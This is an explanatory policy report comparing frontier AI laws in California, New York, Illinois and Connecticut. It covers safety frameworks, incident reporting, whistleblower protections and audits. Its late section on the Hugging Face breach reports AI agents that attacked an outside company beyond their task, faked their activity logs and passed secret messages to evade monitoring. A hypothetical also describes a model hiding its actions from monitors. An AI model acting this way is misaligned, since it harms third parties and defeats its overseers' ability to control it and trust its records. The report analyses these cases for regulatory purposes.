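# Published safety frameworks and whistleblower protections in frontier AI law

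## How can a law bring out what AI companies know about their models' dangers?

Frontier AI laws apply to the few companies that train the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Four American states have enacted one: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 (Governor Kathy Hochul signed a heavily rewritten version in March 2026), Connecticut in May 2026 and Illinois in July 2026. Congress has not enacted one, though the lawyer Jonathan Tam describes several bipartisan bills there. None of the four states requires a model to pass a government safety test before release. Their laws mostly concern what a company has learned about the dangers of its own models and who else can learn it.

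AI developers know more about their models than outsiders do. A developer chooses which tests to run, sees the results first, and can use the model inside the company (these laws call that internal use) before anyone outside can try it. Outsiders see only the released product and whatever the developer decides to publish. California lawmakers wrote in the findings of the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) that the major developers already published safety documents voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's lawmakers repeated this nearly word for word in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the final Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

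### Which companies and which dangers

The four states share most of their definitions because the others borrowed them from California. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). Later rounds of training count toward the total, so fine-tuning can push a model over the threshold even if its original training run stayed below it, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

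A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Most duties fall on these companies, so a start-up that trains a huge model on investors' money but has little revenue has far fewer. In California, New York and Illinois, the civil penalties for failing to publish or report apply only to large developers. The law firm Davis Polk noted that New York's act bars smaller frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk but sets no penalty for doing so.

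Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of a few listed kinds:

- the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
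- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes a model that contributed to forty deaths in each of ten incidents, as well as a model that only repeats information anyone can find elsewhere in much the same form. Connecticut's lawmakers narrowed the definition further by leaving out evasion of control, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes. A Connecticut engineer who fears that a model will escape its developer's control therefore has to連connect that fear to a weapon, or to an unsupervised attack or crime, for it to count as a catastrophic risk.

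California, New York and Illinois also require developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state. The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The third is loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Only this fourth kind can qualify before any harm has occurred, so incident reports will usually not reveal a danger that a company has spotted but that has not yet hurt anyone. Other channels are needed for that information.

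### Four routes out of the company

Those channels differ in who sends the information and who receives it.

A law can require companies to disclose information to the public. California, New York and Illinois require large frontier developers to post a safety framework, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", on their websites. It contains the developer's written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card, the developer's own account of a model's testing and safeguards, can serve as that report.

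A company can also disclose what it knows to a regulator alone. In the same three states, large frontier developers regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and all frontier developers report critical safety incidents to the state. Lawmakers exempted these filings from the public-records laws, so a journalist who requests them can expect a refusal.

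Employees can also take what they know to a regulator, and whistleblower protections bar employers from silencing or punishing those who do. California's new protection applies to "covered employees," the staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general or a federal authority.

California also requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report concerns anonymously. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

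"Confidential reporting" could describe any of these except publication, so the phrase is a poor guide to what a law does. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, for example, credits the Illinois act with "confidential reporting channels", but a reader cannot tell from those words alone whether reports reach the state or stay with the company's directors.

A hypothetical case under California law shows how much the routes to disclosure differ. Suppose a safety researcher at a large frontier developer finds that an unreleased model, already in use inside the company, has been hiding some of its actions from the monitoring software.

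The public learns nothing for now, because the duty to publish a transparency report begins only when the company makes the model available to third parties. If the company shelves the model, the duty never begins. At release, the company publishes a summary of the risk assessment in its own words, perhaps with redactions.

The state's Office of Emergency Services should hear sooner. If the company assesses the catastrophic risk from this internal use, it must send the office a summary, normally within three months. It must also file an incident report within 15 days of discovery if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the company initially judges whether the risk is materially higher, and it writes both documents.

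The researcher could take the finding itself to the attorney general and add details that a company filing is unlikely to contain, such as a manager's decision to ignore the warning. The researcher needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial, or that the company has broken the transparency law. A report through the anonymous channel would instead reach the directors within a quarter, but neither the state nor the public would hear of it unless someone passed it on.

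So a company's disclosures depend on how it judges its own conduct, and disclosures by employees depend on someone being willing to take the risk. The four states combine these two sources in different proportions.

### Which state uses which route

In the table, "yes" means the act itself creates a duty or protection specific to frontier AI. For the route from employee to company, "yes" means the act requires an anonymous internal channel.

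| Law | Company to public | Company to regulator | Employee to regulator | Employee to company | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No (a general labor law covers part of this) | No | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | January 1, 2027; safety framework and independent audit from January 1, 2028 |
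| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | No | No | Yes (largely through an older statute) | Yes | October 1, 2026; internal channel due by January 1, 2027 |

Commentators disagree about the New York row. Cooley reports that the RAISE Act, as Hochul first signed it, had a section protecting employees, contractors and corporate officers from retaliation, and that the 2026 amendment removed it. Cooley seems to be right that the section was removed, but this seems to have happened before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025. The bill as introduced, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, had a section 1422 headed "Protections, rights and obligations of employees". In the version passed that June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, section 1422 is about violations, and no section heading mentions employees.

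New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* records their absence, and the official contents list, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), shows ten sections, none of them on employees. In SB 53's findings, California's lawmakers had named whistleblower protections and public information-sharing together as "key instruments to increase transparency". New York's lawmakers kept close versions of the findings on either side of that sentence but left it out, which looks more like a choice than an oversight.

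New York's workers still have some protection despite the "no" in that row. The state's general whistleblower law, the New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, bars employers from retaliating against an employee who reports to a supervisor or a public body something the employee reasonably believes is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It also protects former employees and independent contractors, a wider group than California's covered employees, and it should protect a worker who reports a breach of the RAISE Act. But New York has no whistleblower rule written for frontier AI, and it doesn't require developers to run an anonymous reporting channel.

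Illinois, like California, protects whistleblowers. Section 20 of the engrossed bill (the version that left the state senate) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars retaliation against covered employees and requires an anonymous internal channel, in wording very close to California's. According to Morrison Foerster, the signed act also includes whistleblower protections. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists "enhanced" internal whistleblower reporting among the features that set Illinois apart. The better-known feature is the independent audit, in which an outside body checks each year whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework.

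The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit and certain other obligations start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill includes the safety framework among the later obligations. On that timetable, protections for employees who report danger will start a year before their employers must publish a framework.

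Connecticut's rules take up one section of a 74-page statute, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), which also covers AI companions and AI subscriptions, among other topics. That section does not require developers to publish a framework or transparency report, or to file anything with the state. It protects reports to a regulator, but more narrowly than California's law does. A frontier developer may not adopt a policy or contract that lets it penalize an employee for activity under section 31-51m of the state's general statutes, an older whistleblower law that protects reports of suspected lawbreaking to public bodies. A separate clause protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk, but it names no outside body to receive the report. Because Connecticut does not require a framework, a developer that ignores its published promises has not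 broken any Connecticut frontier rule that an employee could report.

Lawmakers in California and Illinois used all four routes. New York's and Connecticut's laws share the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds and have almost the same idea of catastrophe, but New York will require developers to publish and file without giving their employees new protection, while Connecticut protects employees but doesn't require developers to publish anything. Connecticut's gap may matter less in practice, since anyone there can read a framework that a developer posts to satisfy California's law, but employees in New York can't rely as easily on another state's protection against being fired.

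## What must developers publish?

New York and Illinois lawmakers copied California's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports mostly word for word, so most of what follows about California's act, SB 53, holds in all three states.

### The safety framework

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, lists ten subjects, and a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches each of them:

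1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. applying safeguards in light of those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
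5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model differs enough from the old one to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that the company carries all of this out;
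10. assessing and managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer decides what to write under each of these headings. A threshold, for example, might be the point at which a model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. The developer chooses the threshold, the test for it and the safeguards that follow. The act does not set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model. The policy analyst Justine Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, points out that neither law requires any specific test, which leaves it unclear how much testing a developer must do to comply.

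A developer could therefore find that its model gives expert help with a chemical weapon, release it anyway, and still meet every publication duty if its framework allowed the release and its report described the finding honestly. Other laws would still apply. A California Legislature bill analysis called the approach "very light-touch", which seems fair. Lawmakers also conceded in the act's findings that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

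The act requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but not to use them. A company that rarely uses them can presumably say so. Developers also have some say in when they owe a new transparency report. If a framework sets a high bar for a substantial modification, a series of modest upgrades could produce a much more capable model without any new report, although the attorney general could argue that the upgrades were substantial whatever the framework called them.

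### Changing the framework

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the review leads to no changes, the developer need not announce that it took place.

A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company under commercial pressure might prefer to loosen a promise than to break it, and publication at least lets outsiders compare the two versions, though they may find out late. If a developer drops a commitment to outside testing on March 1 and releases a model on March 10, it could wait until March 31 to publish the new framework. For the first three weeks after the release, anyone who read its website would think the old promise still stood. The act doesn't specify which version binds the company in the meantime, but the company would be taking a risk, because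 leaving up a promise it had abandoned might count as a misleading statement.

### The duty to keep one's own promises

A large developer must publish its framework and comply with it. The attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't, which makes a previously voluntary safety policy enforceable by the state. The duty to comply is probably the strongest of the public duties, because it governs what the company does with its models and not only what it writes about them.

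Holding companies to the frameworks they publish gives them a reason to be vague. Suppose Company A writes that it will not release a model that passes a certain test of biological-weapons capability until an outside laboratory has checked the safeguards. Company B writes that it weighs test results and expert judgment before each release. Both cover the required subjects, but an outsider could realistically catch only Company A breaking its word.

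### The transparency report

A developer must publish its transparency report before or when it releases the model. There is no waiting period, so outsiders may get no time to read the report before the model is in use.

Small frontier developers must also publish the basic report, which has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces (text or images, for example), its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. None of these items covers the model's dangers, so someone who reads a small developer's report may not learn whether anyone tested the model for help with weapons.

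Large developers must also include summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under the framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow the framework. A company does not have to involve outside evaluators, but it must disclose if it didn't.

Developers must publish only summaries, so they can withhold their test questions, raw scores, transcripts of what the model did and the outside evaluators' own reports. A university scientist can read a company's conclusion but often won't be able to check it. California encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures but doesn't require it, and New York's lawmakers left that encouragement out. The signed Illinois act, in the version the General Assembly passed, requires the summaries to be machine-readable "to facilitate verification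 of model claims". That should make companies easier to compare, but it doesn't give the public the data that the summaries leave out.

Gluck reads the transparency report as including a summary of any risk assessment for internal use. This isn't in the text of the California act, and developers send those summaries to the state in confidence. Still, a framework has to cover internal use, so one could argue that an assessment carried out under it also belongs in the public report once the company releases the model.

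### False statements

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The wording does not limit the ban to documents the act requires, so it seems to also cover blog posts and interviews with executives.

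The ban has an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes that a model is harmless, but has ignored test results from the company's own staff, may be acting in good faith but not reasonably. A company whose tests missed a danger has not broken the rule if it was reasonable to trust those tests at the time. The exception seems sensible because it is hard to establish what a new model can do. It will also give companies room to argue in court, especially as the act doesn't say how much testing is reasonable.

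### Redactions

A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

No official has to approve a redaction in advance, and California's act doesn't require the developer to send the originals to the state. The five-year rule presumably exists so that the attorney general has something to examine if a dispute arises.

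Companies can also avoid the redaction rule, because the act requires only summaries. A company that reduces a worrying test to one bland sentence hasn't redacted anything, so the rule doesn't require it to explain what it cut or keep the fuller version. The main protection against this is the ban on misleading statements, which only helps if somebody finds out what the test showed.

### New York's additions

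In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey compares the California, New York and Illinois acts and describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds only a few differences between the California and New York models that Illinois legislators had to choose between. The differences mostly concern who runs the system and who checks it.

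New York's wording is slightly more demanding. A large developer there must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten subjects, while a California developer must describe how it "approaches" them. Gluck thinks the different verbs may make no practical difference, though "handles" might suggest that lawmakers expected an account of actual practice. The words "in detail", which her comparison doesn't discuss, could matter more. New York's attorney general could cite them to argue that a framework like Company B's doesn't comply with the act at all.

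The larger difference is that New York has given a regulator the power to ask developers for more. According to the New York State Senate's text, the act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the act and can consider new reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. The act's examples include requiring information about what happened after a critical safety incident and requiring developers to send their frameworks to the office.

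So New York's publication duties could grow without another vote in the legislature. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes each year to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and lawmakers would have to adopt them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul complained when she signed New York's original bill that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amended act is closer to California's, but it still lets an office fill in many of the specifics later.

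New York also requires ownership disclosure statements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of running the disclosure system. The statement names the company, its offices and three contacts. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or did so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company need only list owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

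This is about as close as the New York act comes to a license, but the act doesn't let the office refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. It is unclear how much of each statement the public will see. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The act doesn't tell the office to withhold owners' names, so those might be published too. Illinois adopted nearly the same system, with yearly renewal, starting on January 1, 2027.

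New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. These limits will probably exclude few companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Illinois's independent audits

In California and New York, the public documents are based on what companies report about themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires a third party to check the company's claims. The yearly audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

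The Illinois act sets no separate start date for transparency reports, so the duty to publish them seems to begin when the act takes effect, a year before the framework and audit duties. During that year, large developers in Illinois will have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. In practice, they can use the framework they publish for California.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the act that covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal-use risk, the ban on false statements and the redaction rule. That section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to check whether it did. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is any good or whether the models are safe. Company B, with its vague framework, should find the audit fairly easy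 to pass. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the required audit doesn't cover them.

The Illinois act has several rules to keep auditors honest and competent:

- The auditor must have experience of working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may not make the fee depend on the result.

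Even so, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the act doesn't limit how many consecutive years it can use the same one. Illinois doesn't license auditors either. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license and oversee them, and a Virginia law that requires state officials to study a similar scheme.

The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may restrict how the auditor works, for example by requiring the auditor to read documents on company premises or by limiting note-taking and copying. These precautions make sense for information that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon. But if a developer applied them to everything, its auditor would have trouble writing a detailed report.

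That report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", and explain any material deviations and the reasons for them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority. The auditor lists the staff who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they had, explains the method and the kinds of information reviewed, and signs the report.

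Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a high-level summary of the findings and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions". It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, who can ask for access to the report but are entitled under the act only to a redacted version. The developer keeps the unredacted original for the life of the model plus five years, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

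The audited company decides, at least at first, what to redact from the audit report, and the state routinely sees no more than the public does. Illinois lawmakers exempted unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests. They evidently expected officials to obtain such reports sometimes, perhaps during an investigation, but they did not require companies to hand them over. They also set a deadline for publishing an audit report but not for finishing it, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

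Cooley (2026) describes the audit as a move from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their processes work, and compares it with the audits required under the European Union's Digital Services Act. This is partly right, because an auditor who finds that a company skipped a promised test can say so in a signed report, and the company would take a legal risk if its published summary of the finding were misleading. But the audit only checks whether the company followed its process. Illinois does not require anyone to determine whether that process is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

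A developer can satisfy the Illinois act by following a federal standard that the state has designated, but only if that standard includes audits substantially equivalent to or stricter than those Illinois requires. In California and New York, following a designated federal standard can satisfy the rules on incident reports but not the duty to publish.

### The price of not complying

The table gives the maximum civil penalties for large frontier developers.

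| Violation | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish a required document, making a banned false statement or breaking one's own framework, first time | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Any of these again | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Failing to have the annual audit | No such duty | No such duty | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Failing to file an ownership statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

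The maximum penalties are small for the companies concerned. California's $1 million cap is 0.2% of revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue. The $3 million maximum for repeat violations in New York and Illinois is 0.6% and 0.006%, respectively. A company that expected to lose a week of sales by delaying a launch to finish its transparency report might well find it cheaper to pay the penalty.

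Total penalties could exceed the caps, because the caps apply per violation and none of the three acts explains how to count violations. A framework that is missing for a year might count as one violation or hundreds. New York and Illinois set daily fines for the ownership statements but not for missing frameworks, which suggests that lawmakers there didn't intend a missing framework to count as a new violation each day. A court could still treat several misleading statements as separate violations.

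None of the three penalty sections provides for a court order to publish a missing document. The section on violations in New York's final act provides only for fines, although Gluck lists injunctions among the state's remedies. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York and Illinois also expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, while California's act has no comparable statement. A customer who relied on a false safety framework therefore can't sue under the New York or Illinois act, and the courts would have to decide whether one could sue under California's.

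## What do regulators receive that the public does not see?

California's transparency act requires developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as well as reports of critical safety incidents. Developers file both through an online portal, which Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. The public can also report incidents there, but the office only has to review developers' reports.

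### Summaries of risk from internal use

A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another "reasonable" schedule. The act doesn't define "reasonable" or specify who judges whether a schedule is. A developer on a six-month schedule could start using a model in January, find in February that it sometimes evades oversight, and tell the state in July. In New York, according to Cooley, the developer and the regulator must agree on any other schedule.

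A developer that carries out no assessment has nothing to summarize for regulators. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a company has to report only when it assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer assessments or less careful ones. California limits this problem somewhat, because a large developer can't easily skip an assessment it has committed to in its own safety framework, but a vaguely worded framework may not commit it to any.

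The act doesn't list what a summary must contain or expressly let Cal OES demand the assessment it summarizes. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to public statements, so it should apply to the summaries. But an official who has only the summary may have trouble telling whether it is misleading.

Cal OES, California's disaster agency, must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. The act lets the agency pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but that permission doesn't mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find this kind of restriction confusing, because assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information about national security, which is mostly a federal responsibility. Cal OES could hold a summary about a model that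 hides its work from monitoring software, and the federal officials best placed to judge the danger might not know the summary exists.

### Incident reports

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. AGORA's copy of the act lists only four things for the reporting form to include: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A one-paragraph report could therefore comply. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but doesn't have to.

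If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. But most kinds of event count as critical safety incidents only after harm has occurred. Suppose a developer loses control of a model that is interfering with a hospital's equipment, but no patient has been harmed yet. Read literally, the act requires a warning within 24 hours only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the act describes. Other laws might require a warning, and most companies would presumably give one anyway.

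New York gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger. Reports will go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Cooley notes that the department already handles cyber-incident reports from the companies it supervises. Three days is a short time to investigate a complicated failure, but it should be enough to write a short notice. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would interfere with the response, the company could send a simple notice first and the details after it has dealt with the incident. New York's deadline applies from January 1, 2027, so it did not cover the incidents of 2026.

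New York and California also differ in what they receive when a developer follows a designated federal reporting rule instead of the state's. New York requires the developer to send the state a copy of each federal report when it files that report. California can designate a federal rule that doesn't require developers to report to the state, so Cal OES could stop receiving reports from developers that follow it.

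### The public-records exemption

California law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and covered employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act. The exemption covers entire documents, not just their sensitive parts. When a developer redacts a published framework, readers can see that something is missing and usually why. They get no explanation for a confidential filing and may not know it exists.

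Under the act, Cal OES or the attorney general "may" share incident reports with lawmakers and the governor, but must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. CalMatters (2025) reported that the state would share the reports with these officials instead of the public, but the act does not require the state to share them.

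The California constitution requires lawmakers who restrict access to public records to say what interest they are protecting. In this case, they said that releasing the filings could endanger people or hamper the handling of an incident. This makes sense for a report about a weakness that the company hasn't fixed, but the exemption has no expiry date, so it also covers a report about an incident that ended two years ago, for which the reasoning makes less sense.

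Starting January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act doesn't explicitly require the office to publish the report, though a report to the Legislature will probably become public.

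Even a count of incidents alone would be useful, because outsiders currently have no regular way to learn whether anyone has filed a report. But anonymizing incidents will be hard because there are few frontier developers. If the annual report describes one incident of deception, and only one company has discussed deception that year, readers will guess which company it was. The office might avoid this by describing incidents so generally that nobody learns much from them. The annual report also doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public might never find out how many companies sent one.

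### The European version

European regulators receive much fuller documents. Companies can follow the European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk.

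A company that signs this chapter agrees to send its safety framework and a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. It must send the framework unredacted within five business days of adopting or updating it. The model report is due by the time the company puts the model on the European market, and the company may redact it only where national security law requires it. In some circumstances, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

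The model report explains why the company considers the model's risks acceptable, how it tested the model and what safeguards it uses. It includes samples of the model's inputs and outputs from the relevant tests and any available reports from outside evaluators. EU officials could use these samples and reports to question a company's conclusion, while California officials who receive a summary of internal-use risk may have only the conclusion.

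The EU's regulator receives the full framework and model report, but the public is entitled to much less. Companies must publish summaries of these documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as a comparable model they have already assessed. California requires companies to publish a framework and transparency report, but to send its regulator little more than summaries.

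The Code also has its own deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, which run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

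The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. California only invites companies to correct or expand their first report.

The AI Act requires officials to keep sensitive information from companies confidential. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) lets the Commission and EU member states share this information with countries outside the EU if they have a confidentiality agreement. Under such an agreement, American officials might learn about an American company's model from the EU.

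### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally and had not told them to attack anyone outside. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI's statement that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The breach is a useful test of California's four kinds of critical safety incident because it had a real victim but no reported injuries.

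The category for stolen or altered weights doesn't fit. Even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights, OpenAI would have had to report it under this category only if someone was hurt as a result. The act's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition that also counts property damage, but it helps determine which employees the chapter covers and doesn't affect which incidents a company must report.

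The category for harm from a catastrophic risk comes closer to fitting, because the act lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one kind of catastrophe. But the harm from the breach seems to have fallen far short of the act's thresholds. Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited, and a fall in a company's share value wouldn't count.

Many people would first describe this as loss of control, but Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the phrase because the models were pursuing a task that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI didn't need to settle that argument to decide whether to report, because the loss-of-control category also requires a death or bodily injury.

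Deception, the remaining case, is much harder. The answer depends on whether the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, whether OpenAI had designed the evaluation to provoke the deception, and whether the behavior showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it was uncertain whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evidence of deception became stronger in late August. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

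The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI much. The act excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit the deception itself, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

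Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to prove. Most improvements in a model's abilities make a catastrophe somewhat more possible, and breaking into one company's systems is far less harmful than killing 50 people. But the test under the act is whether the model's behavior demonstrates a greater risk, not how much damage it did this time. These models carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, both of which the act lists among the ways a catastrophe could happen. OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". With the faked logs taken into account, the case that OpenAI had to report the breach seems reasonable but not clear.

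At a legislative hearing on August 10, before METR published its findings about the logs, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Cal OES, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is true but doesn't explain why this one didn't have to be reported.

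New York and Illinois copied California's definitions, so it is just as doubtful that the same breach would have to be reported there. OpenAI signed the European Code, whose five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit much better. It is less clear how the Code applies to a model that isn't yet on the European market. If OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, the public wouldn't necessarily know.

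The gap in California's law is partly deliberate. Amendments to the bill narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

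In August, OpenAI also asked California to change the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring might help a developer notice a breach sooner, but the requirement wouldn't by itself make the developer tell anyone. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report the theft of a model or a loss of control even if it harmed nobody.

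### What the public learned, and from whom

The public learned about the Hugging Face breach in stages. The last row of the table comes from the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened the state's lawsuit against OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who disclosed it | Did a frontier AI law require it? |
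|---|---|---|---|
| July 16 | An autonomous AI agent had breached Hugging Face | Hugging Face | No |
| July 21 | The agent ran on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased | OpenAI | No |
| August 10 | California did not consider the breach reportable | Cal OES, at a legislative hearing | No |
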